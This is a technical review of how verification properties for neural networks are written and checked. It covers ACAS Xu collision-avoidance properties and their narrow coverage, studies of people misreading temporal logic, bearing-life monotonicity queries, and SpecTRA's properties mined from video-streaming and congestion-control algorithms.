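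The property covers only half of the encounters that a reader would expect from the phrase "moving towards the ownship". A second query with ψ ≤ −3.10 would cover the other half.

**The size of the region.** The operating ranges above make it possible to compute what share of the input space property 3 covers. It is the product of the shares for the five inputs:

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

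That is one part in 40 million, or one in 20 million with the mirror-image half added. A share of volume isn't a probability, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the input space, and head-on encounters matter more than most. Still, the result "proved for all 42 networks" covers only a very small part of each network's input space. Both aircraft in that part also fly at well over 1,000 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and a reviewer might ask how many unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

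Properties 1 and 2 cover about one part in 5,000 of the input space. Property 4 covers no volume, because it fixes ψ at exactly 0, so an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a degree falls outside it. Its input region is not empty, so it would pass the vacuity check from hardware design, but hardly any measured heading will ever be exactly 0. Replacing ψ = 0 with a small interval around 0 would make the property cover headings that occur in practice. Property 7 covers the whole operating range of its network, and Reluplex could not finish checking it.

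The query also has to include the operating range. Katz and colleagues state some bounds on one side only, such as "at least 980", and leave the other bound to the operating range. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on modifying networks to meet their specifications, prints the missing bounds as infinite, so its version of property 1, read literally, includes intruders with negative speeds.

### When a property fails, which side is wrong?

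Reluplex found violations of properties 2 and 8, and the authors reached opposite conclusions about them.

Property 8 requires the network to advise either weak left or clear of conflict when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The verifier found an input that violates this property. Katz and colleagues found that the network's output on this input disagreed with the lookup table, and concluded that the network was wrong. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

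Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The Reluplex paper reports that this behavior turned out to be acceptable and the property was at fault, because a network that has previously advised a turn tends to advise it again, even for a distant intruder.

If one network out of 36 breaks a property, a training error is a likely cause. If 35 do, they probably share a cause, which here could be the property, the table they all learned from or the common training method. The paper's explanation, a preference for the previous advisory, is incomplete. It explains why clear of conflict is not the best option, but property 2 only requires that it not be the worst. The preference doesn't obviously explain why clear of conflict should score worse than, say, a strong turn in the opposite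 direction. The paper does not say whether anyone looked up the counterexamples in the table, as was done for property 8.

The natural way to judge a counterexample would be to check it against the table the network was trained to copy. If the table agrees with the network, the property requires something the designers never built, and they have to decide whether they want it. If the table disagrees, the network has failed to copy it. This check only shows whether the network is a good copy, since the table may also be wrong. Few people can run it. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that the ACAS Xu data are not public and instead uses a synthetic dataset made from the predictions of one of the published networks, which cannot expose that network's errors.

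Sometimes a violation does not reveal a serious error in either the network or the property. The advice has to change somewhere, so a robustness property that requires a single advisory throughout a region will fail near every boundary between advisories. *Relaxing Local Robustness* therefore loosens the postcondition to allow two neighbouring advisories in a region, such as left and hard left.

Property 2 should have been changed or dropped once an expert judged it wrong, but it was not. *SpecRepair* lists it among its specifications, along with the other nine. A method that repairs a network to satisfy property 2 may remove behaviour that the original team had examined and accepted.

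### Collisions outside the properties

Each of the ten properties constrains a single decision by requiring or forbidding a particular advisory for a given input. But a collision results from a long series of decisions, in which each turn changes the next input. Katz and colleagues suggested, as interesting future work, proving that following the advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran attempted that proof. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the ownship obeys at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards, second by second, from every possible near mid-air collision and checked whether the networks' advice could have led there from a start outside the 60,760-foot range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks. When they found a path to a collision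 in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks.

Their search usually needed less than a minute to find a collision that also happened without rounding. They print four such cases in detail:

- The ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. The authors suggest a longer range.
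- The intruder comes from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the ownship, at 114 ft/s, is already moving out of its path. The system turns it back into the path. Without the advice there would have been no collision.
- With the ownship at 964 ft/s, a near miss follows a long right turn. The final distance is 498.5 feet, only just under the limit of 500.
- The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s and the ownship at 111. Shortly before the collision θ jumps from −π to π, as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and the advice flips from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think that the jump is the likely cause.

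The last case suggests that the missing half of property 3 may be more than a technicality. It involves θ instead of ψ, but the mechanism is the same. Two nearly identical situations are at opposite ends of an input range, and the network gives different outputs for them.

None of the four cases falls under properties 1 to 4, which all require an ownship speed of at least 980 ft/s. The four ownships fly at 111 to 964 ft/s. Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. That proof doesn't extend to the original networks without rounding, but it suggests that the four most widely tested properties mostly examine the system in conditions where it was already safe. Property 5 does cover slow aircraft, but it applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away at the same height, which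 Bak and Tran already count as a near miss.

Random testing does not easily fill the gap. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions on average, nearly all with a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft were at different heights and the difference closed over time, they found 0.07 per 1.5 million. The developers also used 1.5 million simulated encounters in their evaluation, comparing the number of near misses with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a collision like the second one in the list.

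These results are about an early prototype and don't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe. They also don't show whether the fault lies in the compression or in the original table, since Bak and Tran analysed only the networks. Apart from property 2, which the developers in effect withdrew, the networks passed nearly all the checks their developers had thought of, and the collisions happened in situations those checks didn't cover. The counterexamples could be used to write better properties. The tail chase, for instance, suggests a property that forbids turning towards the path of a faster aircraft that would otherwise pass behind or to the side.

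### The same property in scaled numbers and in feet

Much of the review above depended on seeing 1,500 feet next to 980 feet per second. A reviewer who opens a query file usually doesn't see that, because networks tend to work on rescaled inputs. Suppose the scaling maps the operating range of each input to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Property 3 then looks like this in VNN-LIB:

```
(declare-network acas
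  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.47531))
(assert (<= X[0] -0.47038))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.00955))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.00955))
(assert (>= X[2] 0.49338))
(assert (<= X[2] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[3] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[3] 0.5))
(assert (>= X[4] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[4] 0.5))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
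```

The two speeds have identical bounds in the file, although one starts at 980 ft/s and the other at 960, so swapping them would not change the file. Readers are also unlikely to notice that the mirror image is missing, since few will recognise 0.49338 as a heading with a counterpart at −0.49338. The last four lines state the requirement in negated form, as VNN-LIB files must.

In Vehicle, a person can write the property in the original units. Leaving out the definitions of the names and of the scaling, it could read:

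```
@network
acas : Tensor Real [5] -> Tensor Real [5]

closeAhead x = 1500 <= x ! distance <= 1800 and
               -0.06 <= x ! bearing <= 0.06

headOn x = x ! heading >= 3.10 and
           x ! ownSpeed >= 980 and
           x ! intruderSpeed >= 960

clearIsBest x = forall j .
  acas (normalise x) ! clear <= acas (normalise x) ! j

@property
property3 = forall x .
  validInput x and closeAhead x and headOn x =>
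  not (clearIsBest x)
```

Somebody who knows aircraft but not verification can now work out the time to impact. They may also ask why headOn requires a heading of at least 3.10 and excludes headings of at most −3.10. The direction of the scores is set only in clearIsBest, where "<=" means that lower scores are better. A reviewer or author who thinks that higher scores are better will notice the conflict there.

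*Vehicle* (2024) illustrates this style with a car controller. The normalise function converts between the quantities a person would name and the vectors that the network takes as input. All ten properties can share this function, so a reviewer can check the scaling in one place instead of in a hundred constants. The function could still contain a scaling error, which would then affect all ten properties.

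The other high-level language, CAISAR, offers some of the same advantages. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that takes a problem stated once in WhyML, an established language for verifying ordinary software, and passes it to several verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues write that CAISAR reaches more verifiers than Vehicle, while Vehicle's type checker catches mismatches in the size of inputs before verification starts. Neither point concerns physical units. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) gives a grammar for Vehicle in which every measurement has the type Real, so the compiler does not distinguish feet from metres. A person has to notice a mix-up, and experiments are needed to show whether people read such specifications correctly.

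The 2026 paper also describes a feature relevant to Bak and Tran's result: Vehicle can export a network property to an interactive theorem prover, where a person builds a proof step by step and the machine checks each step. The property can then serve as a lemma in a proof about the whole system, including its motion. This would be a severe test of property 3, because anyone who tried to use it to prove that the aircraft never collide would soon find that it doesn't cover an intruder 5,000 feet away, and would have to write the properties that the proof needs.

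### The benchmark today

Nine years on, the ACAS Xu properties remain a standard test for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list 186 ACAS Xu instances in the regular track of the 2026 contest, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. All thirteen tools took part in this benchmark. Brix, Bak and colleagues explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that the wider coverage follows later work by the original authors.

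The contest therefore runs properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that the 2017 paper excluded, and property 2 on nine networks that it did not include. A counterexample on one of these networks is weak evidence about the network's quality. This does not matter for testing tools, because a tool only has to answer the query correctly. The contest also makes the verifiers' progress easy to see. Reluplex needed about four and a half days of computing for the 41 proofs of property 1, while the 2024 contest allowed 116 seconds per instance.

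The 2026 contest added two benchmarks based on the same system, isomorphic_acasxu and monotonic_acasxu, with 50 instances each. Both are available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Judging by the names, they compare two networks or two runs of one network. That would go beyond the single-decision properties of 2017, but it would still fall far short of tracking an aircraft over a minute of flight. The old property 2 remains in the regular track, where finding a counterexample to it counts as a success.

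## Whether people can tell that a formal property says what they mean

The argument for writing property 3 in feet and seconds depends on the assumption that people who can read a property will notice when it is wrong. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have tested a version of that assumption twice, using robots in a simple game instead of aircraft, and people did badly both times.

The robots' properties were in signal temporal logic, which adds time windows and measured quantities to the G and F operators that the chip designers used. G[0,30] (gap > 1) means that the gap stays above 1 from step 0 to step 30, and F[0,30] (x = 8) means that x equals 8 at least once in those steps. Such a formula limits which routes a robot may take across a grid, and the reader has to decide whether every permitted route wins the game.

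Suppose the robot must reach a flag at square (8, 3) within 30 steps and keep away from an opponent who stands still at (5, 3). The formula F[0,30] (x = 8 and y = 3) requires only that the robot reach the flag in time. It permits a winning route around the opponent, but also a straight route along row 3, which loses because it runs into the opponent. To reject the formula, a reader has to look for a losing route that it permits, since finding a winning one doesn't show whether the formula is correct.

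### Two experiments with readers

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, transparent or explainable. Three cited social science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

They then recruited 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, with some from formal methods research groups. Thirteen rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each participant judged a random 30 of 60 cases, choosing one of three answers for each: every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan meets the formula. The last answer corresponds to the empty input region of a vacuous property. Each formula appeared as raw symbols, indented English text or a decision tree.

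The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%, but half of the formulas were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than wrong about formulas that guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right about formulas that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety review, this bias is worse than the opposite one because it can lead reviewers to approve a property that permits failures.

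The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Longer and more deeply nested formulas were not significantly harder, but all the formulas were short (17 to 49 symbols). Participants more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the gap was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not a reliable way to pick out the properties that need a second look.

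A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten formulas as either valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the formula. The results exclude four people who thought aloud during the task and eight who gave up.

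| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, software checked them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes took nearly twice as long, but the differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. The overall 65% is also not an improvement on the first study's 45%, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%.

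The routes give some idea of what went wrong. In the group without checking, 34% of the routes broke the formula they were supposed to illustrate. More surprisingly, participants who wrongly accepted an invalid formula were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than those who rightly rejected it. Those who accepted it understood the formula well enough to follow it, but drew three routes that won. Some of those who rejected it were right for the wrong reason, because the formula did not permit the losing route they had drawn.

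One participant reported that it worked better to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, just as a verifier searches for the worst case.

Both studies come from the same laboratory and use an artificial game. The follow-up had only seven participants who rated their familiarity with formal methods above 3, and Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about real robot validation from their numbers. People with training may well do better. In an earlier experiment that Siu and colleagues reanalysed, students and researchers who knew temporal logic decided whether a given run met a formula. They were right more often, but in two of the three groups they had more trouble with runs that broke the formula.

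Judging one run is also easier than judging every run a formula permits, and some newer tools require users to judge only single runs. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language, but never has to read a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so one wrong label can eliminate the right formula.

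### How much of this applies to boxes

Nobody seems to have run the same kind of experiment on neural network properties, so whether the temporal logic results apply to boxes is a matter of judgement. A box is easier to read because it has no time windows, no nesting, and no "eventually" or "always" to misread, and a reader can take its bounds one at a time.

The affirmation bias probably does carry over, because it concerns how people search for examples and has little to do with the notation. A reviewer of the braking property will think of a parked car 15 metres ahead, agree that braking is correct, and approve the property. The reviewer will think of the van pulling away only when looking for a case where braking would be wrong.

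Reviewing a network property is harder than playing the game in other ways. The game had fixed rules, so every formula had a correct verdict, but an engineer reviewing a braking property may have no written rule for overtaking vans. For an image property, nobody can read bounds on 784 pixels in any format. However, a network property only has to be right within its region.

The experiments suggest a different way to review a box, which is to check individual points in it. Any combination of values within the bounds belongs to the box, so a script can pick a few points, including corners, and convert them to metres and metres per second. The reviewer writes down what the network should do in each case before seeing the postcondition. The reviewer would then at least be answering questions about particular situations instead of "is this property right?", which is easy to answer with yes.

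### A bearing's remaining life

In ForMuLA, a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, engineers derived properties from requirements. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) describes how the partners applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake is less dangerous than one in collision avoidance.

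Two of the requirements were stability and monotonicity. Stability means that small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the estimate. This requirement came partly from the regulator, EASA, whose guidance on machine learning includes objectives for the stability of trained models. Monotonicity comes from the physics and means, roughly, that the estimated life should not increase when the signs of wear increase.

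Even the names of these requirements can mislead. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from a member of the Collins team, uses "stability" for perturbations around training data and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. The team also supplied the network to the verification contest, where "robustness" refers to properties about perturbations around a given point. An official who asked for evidence of robustness in Cofer's sense could receive a proof about perturbations instead.

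Turning a monotonicity requirement into a query involves several choices. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2024) starts with global properties and replaces them with local ones around the points of the test dataset. The local queries are much easier to write and solve, because global monotonicity compares two runs of the network, while around a fixed test point the output of the first run is a known number.

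Here is a toy version with invented values. The network reads the vibration of a bearing at three successive moments, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At the test point the readings are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.40, and the estimated life is 0.60 on its own scale. The property is that raising the readings by up to 10% never lengthens the estimate:

```
(declare-network life
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

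(assert (>= X[0] 0.30))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.33))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.34))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.374))
(assert (>= X[2] 0.40))
(assert (<= X[2] 0.44))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.60))   ; longer life than at the test point
```

The last line needs the strict ">". With ">=", the solver could return the test point itself as a counterexample for any network. Rounding can cause the same problem. If the true output at the test point is 0.6004, the solver finds a "violation" there, so a practical query needs a small tolerance.

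The first six lines have a worse problem because they let each reading rise separately. The solver can raise only the first one, to give 0.33, 0.34 and 0.40. Vibration then starts higher but grows by 0.07 across the window instead of 0.10. An engineer who thinks fast growth is the real warning sign may find a longer estimate reasonable here, but the query would still report a violation. If the requirement is about the level of vibration, the query should raise all three readings together, which takes a few linear constraints in addition to the box.

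In a footnote, Kirov and colleagues distinguish an indicator whose values are monotonic within a time window from an estimated life that is monotonic with respect to that indicator. A reader who sees only the word "monotonicity" can't tell which one a query covers.

They also question their own move from global to local properties. They leave it to future work to show that the move works in practice and to calculate how much it misses. Until then, a proof around each test point does not show what the network does with a bearing whose readings lie between those points.

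Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, thank two people who know bearings, Eric DeWind and David Larsen, for feedback on the estimator and its properties. They also supplied the benchmark's bearing data, so their review was not independent of the data. If the data lacked an unusual kind of wear because nobody had thought of it, the reviewers may not have thought of it either.

Kirov and Rollini call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements. A network that predicted 100 hours of remaining life for every bearing would satisfy both. Ruling out such a network requires a property that links particular readings to a particular range of remaining life. The Collins benchmark in the contest includes some of these "if-then" properties, and these are the properties for which a bearing expert is hardest to replace.

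The numbers in the benchmark need the same scrutiny. According to Ladner and colleagues, the perturbations range from 5% to 40% and affect 2 to 16 inputs, the monotonic shifts range from 5% to 20%, and the if-then properties use ranges of several widths to vary the difficulty. The people who install the sensors would have to say whether any real sensor is off by 40%. The ranges have not changed since the benchmark first appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022).

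### Requirements in English

The Collins team had specialists who could turn a requirement into constraints. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, want users to manage without them. Their main example is the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels can express it, because the beak is in a different place in every photograph. Their software builds a new query for each one:

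1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, which accepts descriptions in ordinary language, draws a rectangle around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle. If the user rejects it, the result is "unknown".
4. A program writes a local robustness property that lets the pixels in the rectangle change and keeps the rest of the image fixed, and an ordinary verifier checks it.

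Elboher and colleagues tested the first two steps on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of German credit applicants, and marked each output right or wrong by hand. Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini, picked the right object in 85% to 98% of the bird requests and the right operation in 95% to 98%. On the credit data, they were right at least 98% of the time.

Finding the object in the picture was much harder. The detector located it in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on how much detail the language model passed on and on the detector's confidence threshold. At least one of the four settings succeeded in 83% of cases, which Elboher and colleagues treat as the method's potential, but the software cannot identify which setting that was. A user could choose if the software showed all the rectangles side by side. Siu and colleagues proposed a similar choice among formulas,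 to avoid people's bias towards accepting a single proposal.

A reviewer now has three things to check, and the first is the sentence. Elboher and colleagues give the example "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." They translate it as a limit on the applicant's age, x′ ≤ 50, together with an unchanged decision. This includes applicants who are exactly 50 and, without a lower limit, applicants aged 5. The sentence could equally be about people who are under 50 today, whatever else about them changes.

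The measured accuracy is little help to a reviewer checking such details. In the instructions that Elboher and colleagues print for the credit data, the language model returns an attribute and an action ("increase", "decrease" or "change"), with no field for the age limit of 50. A translation with the wrong age limit can therefore still count as correct in the test.

The image region can also be wrong. If the rectangle lands on the sky instead of the beak, the verifier checks noise in the sky, the network will probably pass, and the user will take "safe" to be about the beak. Smaller errors are harder to see. A rectangle around a beak also includes some background, and Elboher and colleagues plan to replace rectangles with exact outlines. In their looser settings, the software discards any rectangle that completely encloses another, assuming the larger one is a mistake. If a user asks about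 the head and the beak, it may therefore discard the rectangle around the head.

The user approves only this region, not the constraints, which can differ from the sentence in several ways. For example, the sentence requires the network to classify the bird correctly, but the generated property requires only that the class stay the same. The bird classifier is right on about 75% of images, so for roughly one image in four, a successful proof would show that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.

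The word "occluded" is another difficulty. The instructions for images list nine permitted operations, including removing an object, adding noise and changing the brightness, but not occlusion, so the language model has to pick a substitute. Someone then has to decide which values the hidden pixels may take. If occlusion means painting the beak black, there is only one modified image, and running the network once is enough to check it. If the hidden pixels may take any value, the region includes images in which the bird has the beak of another species, so a change of class might be the right answer.

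A demonstration in the paper shows how easily a requirement can shift. In the text, the user asks whether the prediction can change if "the purple thorn in the bottom" is noisier, but in the accompanying figure the user asks about partially occluding all the purple thorns. The two questions involve different objects and different operations, so the counterexample in the figure doesn't apply to both.

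Elboher and colleagues did not test their software on users, describing such a study as costly and beyond the scope of the paper. Their approval step could be improved with existing technology. Before the verifier runs, the software could sample a few modified photographs from the generated region and ask whether a person would still recognise the bird, much as researchers ask people to rate paraphrased sentences. Users can notice errors such as a beak from the wrong species without knowing the VNN-LIB format.

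## Video streaming and congestion control: expert properties against properties mined from older algorithms

In video streaming and congestion control, two networking jobs that neural networks now do, even an expert can't name the right output for most inputs. This makes properties harder to specify than in bird recognition, where people agree on which species a photograph shows and the only difficulty is writing the requirement down. Researchers have used the two networking jobs to try out a different source of properties, the older programs that the neural networks replace.

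Pensieve is a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video. The video player downloads a film in four-second chunks and stores them in a buffer until they are played. Before each download, Pensieve picks one of six bit rates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher rate looks better but takes longer to download, and the picture freezes if the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives. The network's inputs include the buffer level, recent download times and speeds, the last bit rate and the size of the next chunk at each rate. It learned by trial and error from a reward that rises with the bit rate and falls with freezes and jumps in quality.

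Aurora does congestion control, meaning it decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It receives a short history of three measurements: how quickly the delay is changing, the delay relative to the lowest one seen, and the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It outputs one number, which raises the sending rate if positive and lowers it if negative.

Aurora and Pensieve do well on average but sometimes behave strangely. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. Under certain conditions, Aurora kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum, although the connection was excellent. Pensieve systematically avoided the 1200 and 2850 kbps bitrates, and it performed better once other researchers restored them.

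### What the experts wrote

The first of those findings comes from *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), in which Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, including Guy Katz of the Reluplex paper, wrote properties for both networks by hand. One of their properties for video is that if chunks download faster than they play, the network should eventually avoid the lowest resolution. This is a temporal property, like the request-and-grant formula from chip design, because "eventually" refers to a series of decisions.

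*NN4SysBench*, a set of test problems for verifiers by Lin, He and colleagues, borrows from these properties. In good conditions the video network should not pick the worst resolution, in bad conditions it should not pick the best, and better conditions should never lead to a lower resolution. The congestion control properties follow the same pattern. An engineer would find it hard to object to any of them, but they give little guidance in ordinary situations. For example, the rules about extremes don't settle whether 1200 kbps is a mistake with 12 seconds in the buffer and mixed download times, and Chaudhary and colleagues doubt that a person could judge this either.

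The benchmark's developers grew more cautious over time about how objective their properties were. In *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, He, Wei and colleagues (2022) called properties for computer systems unambiguous and therefore straightforward to develop. That claim is reasonable for the two database tasks they had. In one, a network predicts where a record is stored, and the database contains the correct position. By 2024 the benchmark included video streaming and congestion control, and Lin and colleagues called their own properties subjective, adding that many were "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey".

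The verification results show that the video properties are easy to satisfy. According to the NN4SysBench project page, the verifier α,β-CROWN checked three properties on three sizes of Pensieve, with ten cases for each combination, and proved all 90. Aurora's results are mixed and rather odd. A mid-sized copy never lowered the rate in the ten good-condition cases, but it violated the property in all ten bad-condition cases by raising the rate. The large copy had violations in all ten good-condition cases and only four of the bad-condition ones. Lin and colleagues retrained the networks for their benchmark and warn that a violation on a copy doesn't show that the original is unsafe.

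### Learning properties from older programs

Software engineers faced the same shortage of written requirements long before neural networks became common. Daikon, a tool that Ernst and colleagues presented in 1999, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run, such as a variable never being negative. Ammons, Bodík and Larus gave the approach its name in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They used recorded runs to learn the order in which programs use a software interface. Specification mining of this kind assumes that programs usually behave as they should, so an engineer has to treat the results as suggestions.

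Chaudhary and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks, but they mine properties from the conventional programs that did the job before, not from the network, whose correctness is in question. They use these programs, which they call reference algorithms, because engineers designed them with an understanding of the task and tested them for years in real use. The properties also apply to any network for the same task, unlike properties mined from one network's own activations.

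The SpecTRA software uses two reference algorithms per task. For video, these are a buffer-based algorithm, which mainly looks at how many seconds of video are in reserve, and model predictive control, which plans ahead using a forecast of the connection. For congestion control, they are BBR and Cubic, which run inside operating systems. SpecTRA needs only recordings of what the algorithms did. This is convenient for congestion control, where the code is long and intricate, but the recordings don't show what an algorithm would do in situations it never encountered.

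### SpecTRA step by step

1. **Record.** For video, Chaudhary and colleagues ran both references on Pensieve's 128 training traces, which are records of how a connection's speed changed over time. They obtained 77,981 observations, each with the buffer, the last three download times and the chosen bit rate.
2. **Divide.** SpecTRA cuts the range of each input into equal parts, 100 for video. Four inputs give 100 million cells, so the recordings can reach fewer than one in a thousand.
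3. **Keep shared cells.** It discards every cell that does not contain enough observations from both references.
4. **Pool the choices.** In each remaining cell it combines all the outputs that either reference chose. If the buffer-based algorithm always picked 300 kbps and the predictive one picked 300 or 750, the pooled set is {300, 750}. A cell is "interesting" if the pooled set leaves out at least one of the six rates. If the two algorithms between them used all six, the cell gives no guidance and SpecTRA drops it.
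5. **Cluster.** For each possible set of permitted rates, starting with the smallest sets, it takes the interesting cells whose choices all lie in that set. It groups neighbouring cells with DBSCAN, a method that looks for dense clumps and ignores isolated points.
6. **Draw boxes.** Each clump becomes one property. The precondition is the smallest box around the clump, and the postcondition permits every rate that occurs in its cells.

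The steps are a practical substitute for an optimisation problem. Write Ψ for the set of properties and S for one of them, with bounds l and r on each input. The volume of the set is the sum of the volumes of its boxes:

Vol(Ψ) = Σ_S Π_i (r_i − l_i)

The representation Rep(S) is the share of interesting cells inside the box of S, and the coverage Cov(Ψ) is the share inside at least one box. The number of outputs that S permits is η(S). The problem is then to

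minimise Vol(Ψ), subject to Cov(Ψ) ≥ τ_cov, and for every S: Rep(S) ≥ τ_rep and η(S) ≤ τ_max

Each constraint rules out a trivial solution. Without coverage, the best answer would be an empty set of properties, which has zero volume. Without representation, every cell could have its own tiny box, producing thousands of properties that nobody would read. Without the limit on outputs, one large box could permit everything. Volume is kept small because a large box covers inputs that no reference encountered.

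For video, Chaudhary and colleagues require each box to hold at least 1% of the interesting cells and allow at most five of the six rates. They ask for full coverage, but SpecTRA only gets as close as it can and does not guarantee the smallest possible volume. It produced 30 properties for Pensieve and one for Aurora in under 30 seconds.

### Two mined properties and a pocket calculator

One of the 30 reads:

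buffer 4.0 to 5.0 s, last download 2.8 to 6.6 s, the one before 2.8 to 6.6 s, the one before that 5.4 to 9.2 s ⇒ 300 or 750 kbps

This looks sensible because the player has about one chunk left in its buffer, recent chunks took several seconds to arrive, and a large chunk could freeze the picture. An expert who wrote rules only for extremes would probably have required the lowest rate or set no requirement.

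But a chunk's download time depends on its size, and the property leaves out the bit rate of the earlier chunks. Suppose the last four-second chunk was encoded at 4300 kbps and took 2.8 seconds to download. It held 17,200 kilobits, so the connection carried about 6,100 kbps. At that speed, a chunk at 1200 kbps would arrive in 0.8 seconds, long before the buffer runs out, but the property still forbids it, so the viewer gets a few seconds of needlessly poor picture.

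The same omission does more harm in another of the properties:

buffer 10.9 to 12.3 s, last download 4.1 to 7.9 s, the one before 1.5 to 6.6 s, the one before that 1.5 to 5.4 s ⇒ any rate except 300 kbps

Suppose the connection has just slowed down, and the last chunk took 7.9 seconds to download even at 300 kbps, so the connection now carries about 150 kbps. Another chunk at 300 kbps would also take 7.9 seconds, which the buffer can cover. A chunk at 750 kbps would take almost 20 seconds and freeze the picture for at least seven. The property forbids 300 kbps, the only safe choice. The braking property had a similar problem with the overtaking van, but here the network receives the relevant information and only the property omits it.

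### Support and confidence

To compare mined and hand-written properties, Chaudhary and colleagues use two measures from data mining. Support is the share of recorded observations that meet the precondition of at least one property. Confidence is the share of those observations that also meet the postcondition of every property that applies to them. These are the results on recordings that SpecTRA had not used to build its properties:

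| Whose decisions | Hand-written: support | Hand-written: confidence | Mined: support | Mined: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based (video) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Predictive control (video) | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Pensieve, small | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Pensieve, original size | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Pensieve, big | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| BBR (congestion) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
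| Cubic (congestion) | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote the expert properties by hand. On the buffer-based algorithm's decisions, these properties have almost perfect confidence, reaching 1.0 on the training recordings, but their support is low. The test recordings contain 27,837 observations, so a support of 0.01 is about 280 of them. Confidence is calculated only from those 280, and the algorithm's behaviour in the rest does not affect it. If no observation meets a property's precondition, its confidence is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. Support is therefore a statistical relative of the vacuity check. In that check, the solver only has to find one input that meets the precondition, while support measures what share of inputs from actual use meet it.

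Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the properties from the 2023 verification contest. They report that these had zero support on the reference data for both tasks, meaning that no recorded situation fell in any of the regions, so they left these properties out of the comparison.

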